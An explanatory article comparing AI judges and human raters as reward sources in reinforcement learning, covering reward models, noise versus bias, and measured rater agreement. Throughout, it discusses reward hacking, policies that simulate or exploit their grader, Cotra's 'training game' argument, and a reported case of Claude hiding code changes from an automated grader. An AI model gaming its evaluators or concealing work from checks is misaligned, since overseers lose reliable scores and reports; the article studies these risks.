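# Whether AI judges are easier for trained models to predict than human raters

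## Who scores a model's outputs, and what predicting the scorer means

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and an evaluator gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever the evaluator scores highly.

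For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward by checking a maths answer against the known solution or running code against its tests. No such program exists for much of what people ask of an assistant, such as a summary or a piece of advice, so the reward has to come from a judgement. Paid human raters used to make most of these judgements, but other language models now make many of them. A policy that learns to predict its evaluator is therefore often predicting a language model instead of a person. AI judges may be easier to predict than human raters, and they may also be easier to fool, which is a separate question.

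### Three routes from a judgement to a reward

The oldest of the three routes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study that tried all three, set out the standard recipe. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one. The summarisation dataset in that study held about 92,000 such choices. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce them. It takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training minimises the average of

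$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater turned down, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The part after the logarithm is the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the rater actually made: a gap of 0 between the two scores means 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

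Reinforcement learning begins only after the raters have finished their work, and the reward model scores every answer the policy writes. Developers often penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point, because it can otherwise end up writing text that the reward model scores highly but any reader would find poor or odd. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of by doing better work.

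In the second route, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human raters and the rest of the process stays the same. Lee and colleagues gave a general-purpose model instructions and the two answers, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to replying "1" and "2". Because the order of the answers affects the choice, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results into a label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. They then trained a reward model on these labels. They describe this step as a form of distillation, in which a small, fast model learns the preferences of a large, slow one.

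In the third route, an AI judge grades each answer as the policy produces it, without a reward model. An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to score or compare outputs. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. The procedure averages the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1 to get the reward. For example, if the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average is 7.5 before rescaling.

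More recent versions use a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a good answer should meet. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the judge receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and outputs True or False. The policy earns the criterion's weight if the output is True. In *SIGMA* (2026), a single model both writes the answers and judges them. Each criterion is judged in a separate call so that one verdict can't influence another, and the judge never receives the reasoning that the policy wrote before its answer. The reward is the share of criteria judged to be met.

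Direct judging avoids a weakness of the other two routes that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model usually learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. An off-the-shelf judge was not trained on that narrow sample. However, it has to run on every answer throughout training, whereas a labelling model labels its examples only once.

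### Two chains, each ending in a machine

In both RLHF and RLAIF, a model usually scores the policy's outputs. In RLHF, human raters' judgments are collected into a dataset, which is used to train a reward model, and the reward model's scores are used to train the policy. In RLAIF, a labelling model or judge follows written instructions, and its judgments are used to train the policy either directly or through a reward model. A policy trained with RLHF can exploit the raters' weaknesses, to the extent that the reward model has copied them, as well as the reward model's mistakes about what the raters like.

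Training labeled "RLHF" can be even further removed from human raters than this. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, defines RLHF as reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. It takes its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but leaves the human choices out of the training run, and a publicly available reward model generates all the rewards. Results from such a run are evidence about reward models and only indirectly about human approval.

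The conclusions a comparison can support depend on which links differ. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained both reward models from the same small model and changed only the source of the labels. People liked the two resulting summarisers equally well. A direct AI judge and a reward model trained on human labels differ in both whose preferences count and what kind of model applies them. If the policy exploits one scorer more than the other, either difference could be the reason.

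Some pipelines fall between these routes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses several frontier models to score sample answers against a rubric, takes the median score for each criterion, and trains a smaller judge on those medians before using it to score any policy. Taking the median reduces noise (variation in verdicts that averages out over many ratings) but does little to reduce systematic bias (error in the same direction each time) if most of the frontier models share it.

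### Why developers replaced the raters

The first reason for using AI judges was money. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model to follow complex instructions, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and the judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Each step had 32 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt and about seven criteria per answer, so the judge gave roughly 95,000 verdicts in total. That is slightly more than the number of human choices in the whole summarisation dataset above. Even a small experiment can need as many judgements as a large labelling campaign produces, which is also why people almost never score a policy's answers directly.

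Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), which makes fast human judgement hopelessly impractical. A person reading at an ordinary pace would need about fifty hours to get through a million tokens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to supply the reward for the next generation, while people design the rules of judgement and audit the results. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that people struggle to tell a model's good work from its bad when the model outperforms them at the task, a problem that more money would not solve.

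The clearest published case of the change is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company still uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with the policy network itself, which judges outputs using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the network to judge as well as to answer, and the report describes the human contribution as a "minimal set of diverse human annotations". The report also calls the resulting scores highly robust, but this is the developer's own assessment, and the judge shares all its weights with the model it scores.

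AI judges also grade finished models. Anthropic (2026) tests the political even-handedness of its Claude models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints, and another Claude model grades the answers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had an AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A policy that has learned to predict AI judges in training will therefore face similar judges when its developer evaluates it.

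### Three senses of "predictable"

People who call an AI judge predictable may mean any of three things. Consistency is how often an evaluator repeats its own verdicts, or how much a group of evaluators agrees. Forecastability is how accurately another model can predict the evaluator's verdicts. Exploitability is how easily training produces outputs that score well without being good. Measuring it requires a gold standard, an independent check on quality to compare the scores with.

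Suppose three graders mark answers to 17 × 24, which is 408. The first uses a correct answer key, so the marks are consistent, any pupil who can multiply can predict them, and only an answer of 408 earns full marks. The second uses a key with a misprint, 480. These marks are just as consistent, but a pupil who multiplies correctly will predict them wrongly, while a pupil who submits enough guesses will eventually find that 480 earns full marks and can keep submitting it. The third grades by impression and passes a wrong answer 30% of the time if the working is short and 55% of the time if it is long. Given the same long wrong answer twice, this grader repeats the verdict only about half the time, so nobody can predict a single mark much better than by tossing a coin. But a pupil who cannot multiply at all can still nearly double their average mark by padding the working.

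*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark answers to factual questions, warns that less capable judges used in training may accept excessively long wrong answers, and that the policy then learns from the mistake.

An agreement rate alone does not show whether an evaluator is exploitable. A forecastable evaluator is not necessarily flawed, since a student who knows the subject can predict every mark from a grader with the correct answer key. Consistency is a property of the evaluator alone, while forecastability also depends on the forecaster. A policy that shares the judge's training, for example, may forecast it better than one that does not. Exploitability depends on the task as well, because a policy has little to gain from the evaluator's mistakes when honest work is easy.

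### A habit, or a picture of the grader

A policy can exploit an evaluator without representing it. If long answers have scored well, training strengthens whatever in the network produces long answers, and the policy writes them out of habit. A different policy might represent the grader explicitly, work out what it probably checks, and write for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, reserves the term "reward-seeking" for this second case, in which the policy represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary by setting, so the same model may act out of habit in ordinary chat and reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training. Researchers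 at OpenAI use a related term, "metagaming", for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes.

If a model that pads its answers out of habit comes to believe that the grader prefers brevity, it will keep padding, while a reward-seeking model will shorten its answers. Højmark and colleagues based their measurement on this difference. They fine-tune two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then measure how far the copies' behaviour diverges. Habits can form whenever the grader is predictable in the sense of being exploitable, because training finds the exploits by trial and error. Predictability in the sense of being forecastable matters most when a policy represents its grader, because such a policy can aim for a verdict it has never received.

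A policy can earn a high score by learning to do the task or by learning what the grader rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the training-time judge applies it, rather than to meet the goal the rubric stands for. If the grader is easy to predict, training may favour a policy that aims at the grader's verdict, especially since, as Højmark and colleagues argue, this strategy works across many different tasks. Wherever the grader rewards what the developer intended, the two kinds of policy behave identically and earn the same reward, so training cannot penalise the wrong one. They behave differently later, when the grader is absent or mistaken. Anthropic reports a modest example from its own training exercises, in which Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work so that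 the work would pass.

The claim is that AI judges are easier to exploit than human raters because a judge is a fixed model, so its errors recur, and because it often shares training data or even weights with the policy, which helps the policy find those errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton state that convincing an AI judge to give a high reward is often easier than solving the task.

The counter-claim is that a policy can also learn to exploit human raters' weaknesses, and that RLHF passes those weaknesses through a reward model that is fixed and fallible. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) treats rubrics as exploitable but points out that a rubric, by contrast, splits the AI judge's reward into parts that developers can audit. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards.

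## What theory says about noise, bias and access

An evaluator's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has three parts:

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $b$ is systematic bias, such as a bonus for bullet points, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which averages zero for any given answer. Training pushes the policy towards the highest average score. Averaging removes $\varepsilon$, so in the long run the best-scoring policy is the one with the highest average $q + b$. Unlike bias, noise doesn't change which policy that is, but it does affect how long training takes to reach it.

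Most of this theory concerns exploitability. The grader with the misprinted answer key has no noise ($\varepsilon$) but a large bias ($b$). But a bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score is harmless, because training responds only to differences between answers.

### Noise slows training and bias redirects it

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, in *On Training in Imagination*. Zero-mean noise leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged. It makes individual updates more erratic, but that effect shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Bias shifts every update, and more attempts don't remove the shift. Many cheap, noisy scores can therefore be better value than a few careful ones, provided that the noisy scores are unbiased.

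For pass/fail verdicts, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled the whole course of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, and let $J$ be the share of right answers that the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether wrong answers die out. A grader that passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.3, and in the model it still trains the policy to perfect accuracy, only more slowly. At $J = 0$ the policy learns nothing, and below zero the wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues flipped rewards at random on Python programming tasks and found the turning point where the model puts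 it.

But real training runs stop early. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that in Rad and colleagues' experiments the policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards but only 14.6 to 16.0 when $J$ was 0.3. Random flips also bring the average scores of right and wrong answers closer together. This makes the penalty for moving away from the starting model larger relative to the reward, so extra training may not close the gap in performance. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and similarly concludes that the policy still improves, but from a weaker signal.

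In RLHF, label noise can also turn into bias. A reward model learns from a finite set of labels, and any noise that doesn't average out in that set becomes a fixed error that affects the policy throughout training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that noisy preferences could leave a reward model's test accuracy high while the performance of the policy trained on it dropped sharply.

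Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker exists, and added errors to the checker's verdicts. Randomly flipping verdicts delayed learning but barely changed the final result. To test systematic errors, they made the checker pass any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound working, and its accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with the perfect checker.

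Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call conditional advantage, which measures how good the outputs containing a trigger are by the perfect checker's standard:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*(y_i)$ is how far the true reward of output $y_i$ is above or below the average for its prompt. A trigger that is common at the start and associated with bad outputs leads to collapse, while one associated with good outputs leads to a plateau. A rare trigger associated with bad outputs tends to disappear before training can reinforce it. The checker's initial error rate is not enough to predict the outcome. In one experiment, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but training went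 worse.

A grader can therefore have a bias that the policy never exploits. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests that pass some faulty programs by accident and found that training did not increase the share of faulty programs among the policy's outputs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

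### A worked example: 55% against 95%

Suppose that a padded answer is exactly as good as a plain one. Human raters prefer the padded answer 55% of the time, and an AI judge prefers it 95% of the time. A statistician who wanted to tell the human tilt from the toss of a fair coin, at the usual 95% confidence level, would need about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.05^2} \approx 380$$

comparisons. For the judge, a handful would do, since a fair coin gives six heads in a row only once in 64 tries. The policy runs no such test, but its updates average over scores in a similar way, so the two figures give a rough idea of how soon each tilt stands out from the noise.

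380 is a small number by the standards of training. Lee and colleagues' human dataset and the small *Autorubric* run each held more than 90,000 verdicts, and training at that scale will find both tilts. If the human tilt were exactly 50%, there would be no flaw to find, however long the training ran. Once the tilt is 55%, increasing it to 95% mostly makes the flaw quicker to find.

A reward model narrows the difference further. If it fits the human choices exactly, it scores the padded answer higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. The raters gave the padded answer only a slight edge and often contradicted one another, but the reward model adds the same 0.20 every time. A reward model that fits the AI judge's choices adds $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study of RLHF, give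 the formula for the best possible policy when training penalises movement away from the starting model $\rho$:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a model pads half its answers before training and $\beta = 0.1$, the human bonus multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so the trained policy pads 88% of the time. With the judge's bonus, it pads practically 100% of the time. With $\beta = 0.03$, the human bonus alone raises padding to 99.9%, so a bias that is barely visible in the raters' choices can still end up in nearly every answer. Ziegler and colleagues used both values of $\beta$ for summarisation, but they also rescaled their rewards, so these percentages are only an illustration.

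Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, show how the clarity of a preference affects learning. In general, their bound on the loss from following an imperfect reward model is proportional to the cube root of the model's squared error. As preferences approach unanimity, the bound becomes proportional to the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, this lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.001, ignoring constants. Luo and colleagues meant this as an argument for clear human feedback, but their theorem treats whatever produces the choices as the true reward, so it applies equally to a clear preference for padded answers.

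The size of the bias matters more when padding makes an answer worse. Suppose the harm is slight, so that an evaluator with no preference about length would choose the plain answer 62% of the time. That is a penalty of 0.49 in the units above, which outweighs the human bonus of 0.20. Raters now prefer the plain answer about 57% of the time, and training on their choices removes the padding. The judge's bonus of 2.94 outweighs the penalty, so the judge still picks the worse answer 92% of the time. A large bias can therefore make the policy give up real quality, while a small one decides only between answers that are nearly equal.

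Human raters can also have systematic biases. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. One of the resulting policies copied whole sentences in 98% of cases, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The team suspected that some raters checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Adding raters does not help if they all take the same shortcut. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared conditions can push raters' choices in the same direction, and that a reward model is likely to learn the shift.

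### Why an AI judge might be easier to predict

An AI judge is one fixed function, whereas human raters are a changing group of people who disagree. A policy that learns what the judge rewards can keep exploiting it, while a trick that works on one rater may fail on the next. This argument is strong when people score the policy's answers directly, but RLHF usually trains the policy against a reward model fitted to human ratings, which is also a fixed function. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model merges differing raters into a single ranking. The ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by how often, on average, they beat the alternatives. If 55% of raters always prefer padded answers and the other 45% never do, the reward model favours padding.

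Access is a better argument, because an AI judge can score every answer the policy writes for as long as the developer pays for the computing. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human labels for a summarisation policy, while their reward model scored 2 million attempts. A quirk that affects one verdict in 200,000 would probably be missing from the labels but would come up about ten times in the scores. Under RLHF, a human quirk that is missing from the labels cannot affect the policy, whereas the policy can find any weakness of a direct AI judge if it happens to write the right kind of answer. However, the reward model's own mistakes are just as exposed, so the argument supports a difference between machine judges and human raters more strongly than a difference between RLAIF and RLHF.

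Repeatable verdicts also help the policy, because a loophole that works every time brings more reward than one that works only sometimes. In one of Egashira and colleagues' variations, according to Gupta and Joshi, the trigger word produced an undeserved pass only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it. This is consistent with noise averaging out, since an unreliable loophole adds a smaller bonus on average, and honest work may then earn more reward.

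A policy may also learn about its judge from its training data, which can include published research on the weaknesses of AI judges. Gupta and Joshi, for example, cite a survey of these judges' biases and the attacks that work on them. A policy that had learned of a flaw this way could be easier to train to exploit it, because it wouldn't first have to find the flaw by chance. But people have been writing about human biases for much longer, so training data may also help a policy predict human raters.

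### Why human raters might be easier to predict

Language models learn mostly from text written by people. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, argues that a model must pick up some intuitive psychology to predict many kinds of writing accurately. Human feedback then adds information about what raters look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. A model may therefore begin reinforcement learning knowing much more about people than about any particular AI judge.

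A model that knows a lot about people in general may still know little about a particular group of paid raters working under particular instructions. The shortcut in Ziegler and colleagues' study came from the rating task, so a model could hardly have learned it from general writing about people. Individual raters are also hard to predict when they often disagree, as they did in that study. But the policy only has to predict the average rater's judgment, which is easier and is also what the reward model stores.

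A stronger judge may have fewer errors to exploit. If $b$ is close to zero everywhere, even a policy that predicts the judge perfectly can raise its score only by doing good work. The evidence that Gupta and Joshi collected supports this only roughly. In one study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. In another, a checker with far higher accuracy than its rival on a fixed test improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, but training steers a policy toward the errors that raise its score.

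Developers can also change an AI judge, by rewriting its prompt or replacing the model, faster than they can retrain human raters. If training alternates between two judges, the policy responds to the average of their biases. Equal and opposite biases cancel, as when one judge rewards padding and the other penalises it, but shared biases remain, and judges built on similar models may share many. Egashira and colleagues tested the most favourable case, alternating a faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker for one step in every ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required using it for one step in every two, and in most cases the policy still produced the trigger alongside its correct working.

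### Learning to simulate the evaluator

The arguments so far treat the policy as drifting towards high scores. An older argument concerns what the policy might learn to compute during training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers also train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using answers from people who have watched the video. Two different procedures would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts into words what the system has inferred about the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two give the same answers whenever people can see what is going on, but different answers when a thief has tampered with the camera so well that nobody watching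 could tell.

If the people who supply the training answers never make a mistake, a model that simulates the evaluator and one that reports honestly earn the same reward, and Christiano and colleagues do not think it is obvious which one training would find. If people make systematic mistakes, the simulator has the advantage because it reproduces them. Random noise gives it no advantage because it cannot predict which answers will be marked wrongly. Suppose an evaluator marks 10% of answers wrongly. If it makes the same mistakes every time, a perfect simulator matches 100% of its verdicts and an honest reporter matches 90%. If the mistakes are random, both match 90%.

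A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a way to turn the system's own concepts into human ones. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity in the hope of favouring the translator. They concluded that this might not work, because translation becomes harder as the system's model of the world grows larger and stranger. The simulator may also add less complexity than it seems to, because a system that predicts the world well already needs a good model of human behaviour and could reuse it to answer questions.

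Cotra's essay extends the argument from answering questions to behaviour in general. It describes a hypothetical model that understands its training well and learns to make its work look as good as possible to its evaluators, knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". On this account, hiring more thoughtful raters would not stop the behaviour, because the model would then look for whatever those raters miss. Even if the developers removed every chance to gain by deception, honesty would only earn as much reward as playing the training game. The essay assumes a very capable model and developers who take only basic precautions, so it is an argument about incentives and does not estimate how often real models behave this way.

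Both arguments carry over to an AI evaluator, with some changes. The simulator must reproduce a language model's verdict instead of a person's, which may be easy if the policy and the judge are similar models, and easier still if they share weights. Simulation also has a larger advantage when a judge repeats its mistakes exactly than when raters' mistakes vary. On the other hand, the diamond example depends on the system knowing something its evaluator does not. An AI judge may understand more of the policy's work than a hurried rater does, and honest answers would then be marked down less often.

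In the extreme case, the judge has exactly the same information as the policy, and simulating the judge amounts to reporting the policy's own assessment. That removes the incentive to deceive, but also the check on the policy's errors. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied training in which the policy's confidence in its own answers supplies the reward. Greater confidence makes the reward more accurate when the policy's top answer is correct, but less accurate when that answer is wrong, in which case training reinforces the mistake.

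### The size and direction of the bias

None of these arguments determines the value of $b$. The 55% and 95% in the example are invented, and for some other flaw, such as a weakness for flattery, the human figure might be larger. The direction of error varies even among models. Gupta and Joshi report that one language model used as a maths grader passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a reward model tested in another study passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Both make systematic errors, but a policy can gain far more undeserved reward from the first. Comparing AI judges with people requires verdicts from both on the same answers. It also requires a gold standard, because a judge that picks the longer answer 95% of the time has no bias if the longer answer is better 95% of the time.

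## How consistent and how predictable AI and human verdicts are when measured

A few studies have collected verdicts from AI judges and people on the same answers. Most measure consistency, which only requires comparing the verdicts with one another. Measuring predictability requires a second model to predict the verdicts in advance. The consistency results conflict, mainly because agreement depends on the answers as well as the raters.

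### How researchers measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when the raters are careless. If two people each answer "yes" to 98% of questions and choose at random which ones get a "no", they will agree about 96% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. On a rating scale, a gap of four points counts as a larger disagreement than a gap of one.

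Other studies report a correlation, $r$, which is 1 if two raters' scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Two raters can have a correlation of 1 even if one scores every answer ten points higher than the other.

### Two studies with opposite results

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared the analyses with the court's own reasoning. They recorded whether each of four legal steps was present and rated its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. Agreement on comprehensiveness, measured by alpha, was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. But each AI judge's scores correlated weakly with the students' average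 (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges share a pattern that differs from human judgement.

The students disagreed less than an alpha of 0.09 suggests, since their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But most ratings were 4 or 5, so two picked at random would usually be close too, and alpha discounts agreement expected by chance. This effect is clearer in the yes-or-no question of whether a step was present. Any two students gave the same answer 96.9% of the time, but they marked about 98% of the steps as present, so chance alone would produce about 96.4% agreement. The students were 0.5 percentage points above chance out of a possible 3.6, which gives a chance-corrected score of 0.14.

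The judges' ratings also clustered near the top, but less tightly. A missing step scored 0 for comprehensiveness, and when GPT-5.4 had no guidance on the legal test, the judges marked 8% of steps as missing and the students 4%. If the judges agreed on those zeros, that could explain part of their higher alpha. The same three judges were far more consistent than the students on comprehensiveness but no more consistent on a separate rating for conciseness, which had no zeros. There the judges' alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11.

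In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that people agreed with each other far more than two small AI judges did. Nine people and the two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between pairs of people averaged 0.967, while the correlation between the two models was 0.531.

The difference in the answers being judged probably explains much of the contrast. Tiwari's came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small gives many plainly wrong answers, so people can easily tell good from bad. GPT-5.4's legal analyses were nearly all competent, so the students had to make fine distinctions. The AI judges also differed. Raina and colleagues used frontier models, while Tiwari used small ones that may have been unable to check some of the answers. Llama's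 scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the human average on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics. A correlation of 0.967 is also unusually high for people scoring independently on a 100-point scale, and Tiwari does not describe the nine raters, so other groups may have a much lower correlation.

Human agreement on comparisons between two answers also depends on the material. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared a model's research proposals with proposals drawn from published papers. They could choose either proposal or a tie, and all three agreed on only 5% to 12% of the pairs, depending on the criterion. Three people choosing at random among those options would all agree 11% of the time. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, people were unanimous on 1,132 of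 1,814 comparisons (62%), according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025). Bavaresco (2025) reports that how well AI judges match people depends on the task, the property being rated and the expertise of the human raters.

### Repeating the same verdict

A policy usually trains against one judge at a time, so the judge's consistency with itself matters most. Tiwari's judges scored every answer three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

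Llama's scores were also 23 points higher than people's on average. The low correlation shows that the judge's errors differ from one answer to the next, which matters because a uniform 23-point bonus would do no harm in training. If the human average is treated as correct, nearly all of Llama's error is systematic bias rather than noise. A policy could learn to exploit such errors, but Tiwari did not train one, so the study measures consistency and accuracy but not exploitability.

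How often an AI judge gives the same score to the same answer depends partly on how developers run it. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might give. If developers always take the most probable score, the judge will repeat its score almost every time, even when the next score is nearly as probable. Wang and colleagues measured how widely these probabilities were spread when GPT-4o scored chatbot answers. The standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.041 when the model wrote out its reasoning first and 0.116 when it did not. They suggest that the judge's writing follows one line of argument, and the alternatives lose most of their probability as a result.

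This extra consistency often made the judge less accurate. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B identified the better answer in 72.7% of comparisons when it reasoned first and 79.3% when it did not. Both figures use the probability-weighted average of the possible scores.

A judge that gives the same verdicts every time can still contradict itself, by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested for such cycles on long answers to questions. GPT-4o produced them in 4.7% of the cases tested, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. The study did not run the same test on people.

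Neither Tiwari nor Raina and colleagues asked anyone to score the same answer twice, so their human figures combine differences between people with each person's own inconsistency. The repeat rates for AI judges measure only each judge's own inconsistency. Comparing Llama's 97.3% with the law students' alpha of 0.09 would therefore exaggerate the difference in consistency between AI judges and people.

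### Irreducible error in conference reviews

A larger comparison uses reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed about 27,900 human reviews and roughly as many each from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all on the same set of papers. Each review rates a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Kitch and Shah calculated how closely any single rule could predict the overall score from the three ratings. The rule can take almost any form, as long as a higher rating never lowers the predicted score. The error of the best such rule is what they call irreducible error:

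$$E = \min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)^2$$

Here $x_j$ is the set of three ratings in review $j$, $y_j$ is its overall score, and $f$ is the rule. Suppose four reviewers each give a paper 3 for soundness, presentation and contribution, but their overall scores are 5, 6, 6 and 8. Because the ratings are identical, $f$ must predict the same score for all four. Predicting the average, 6.25, minimizes the mean squared error, which is then about 1.19.

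The irreducible error was 1.251 for the human reviewers, 1.139 for Llama and 0.321 for GPT-4o. The square roots of these figures show that the best rule's prediction of an overall score is typically off by about 1.1 points for a human reviewer, almost as much for Llama and about 0.6 for GPT-4o.

Human reviewers should be harder to fit with one rule, because some care most about novelty and others about rigour. A single model does not combine the priorities of different reviewers, which is consistent with GPT-4o's low figure but not with Llama's. Kitch and Shah do not explain the gap between the two models and say that their analysis is not comprehensive enough to draw conclusions. Llama's scores may have been more random, or may have depended on things that the three ratings do not capture.

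GPT-4o's figure may also make it look better than it is. An evaluator that gave every paper a 6 would have an irreducible error of zero, and GPT-4o used only part of the scale for its three ratings. Its error would be lower simply because of this if its overall scores were bunched together too. Still, GPT-4o's rule was much closer to the human rule than Llama's was. The mean squared difference from the human rule's predictions was 0.971 for GPT-4o and 5.157 for Llama, or typical differences of roughly one point and more than two points on the ten-point scale.

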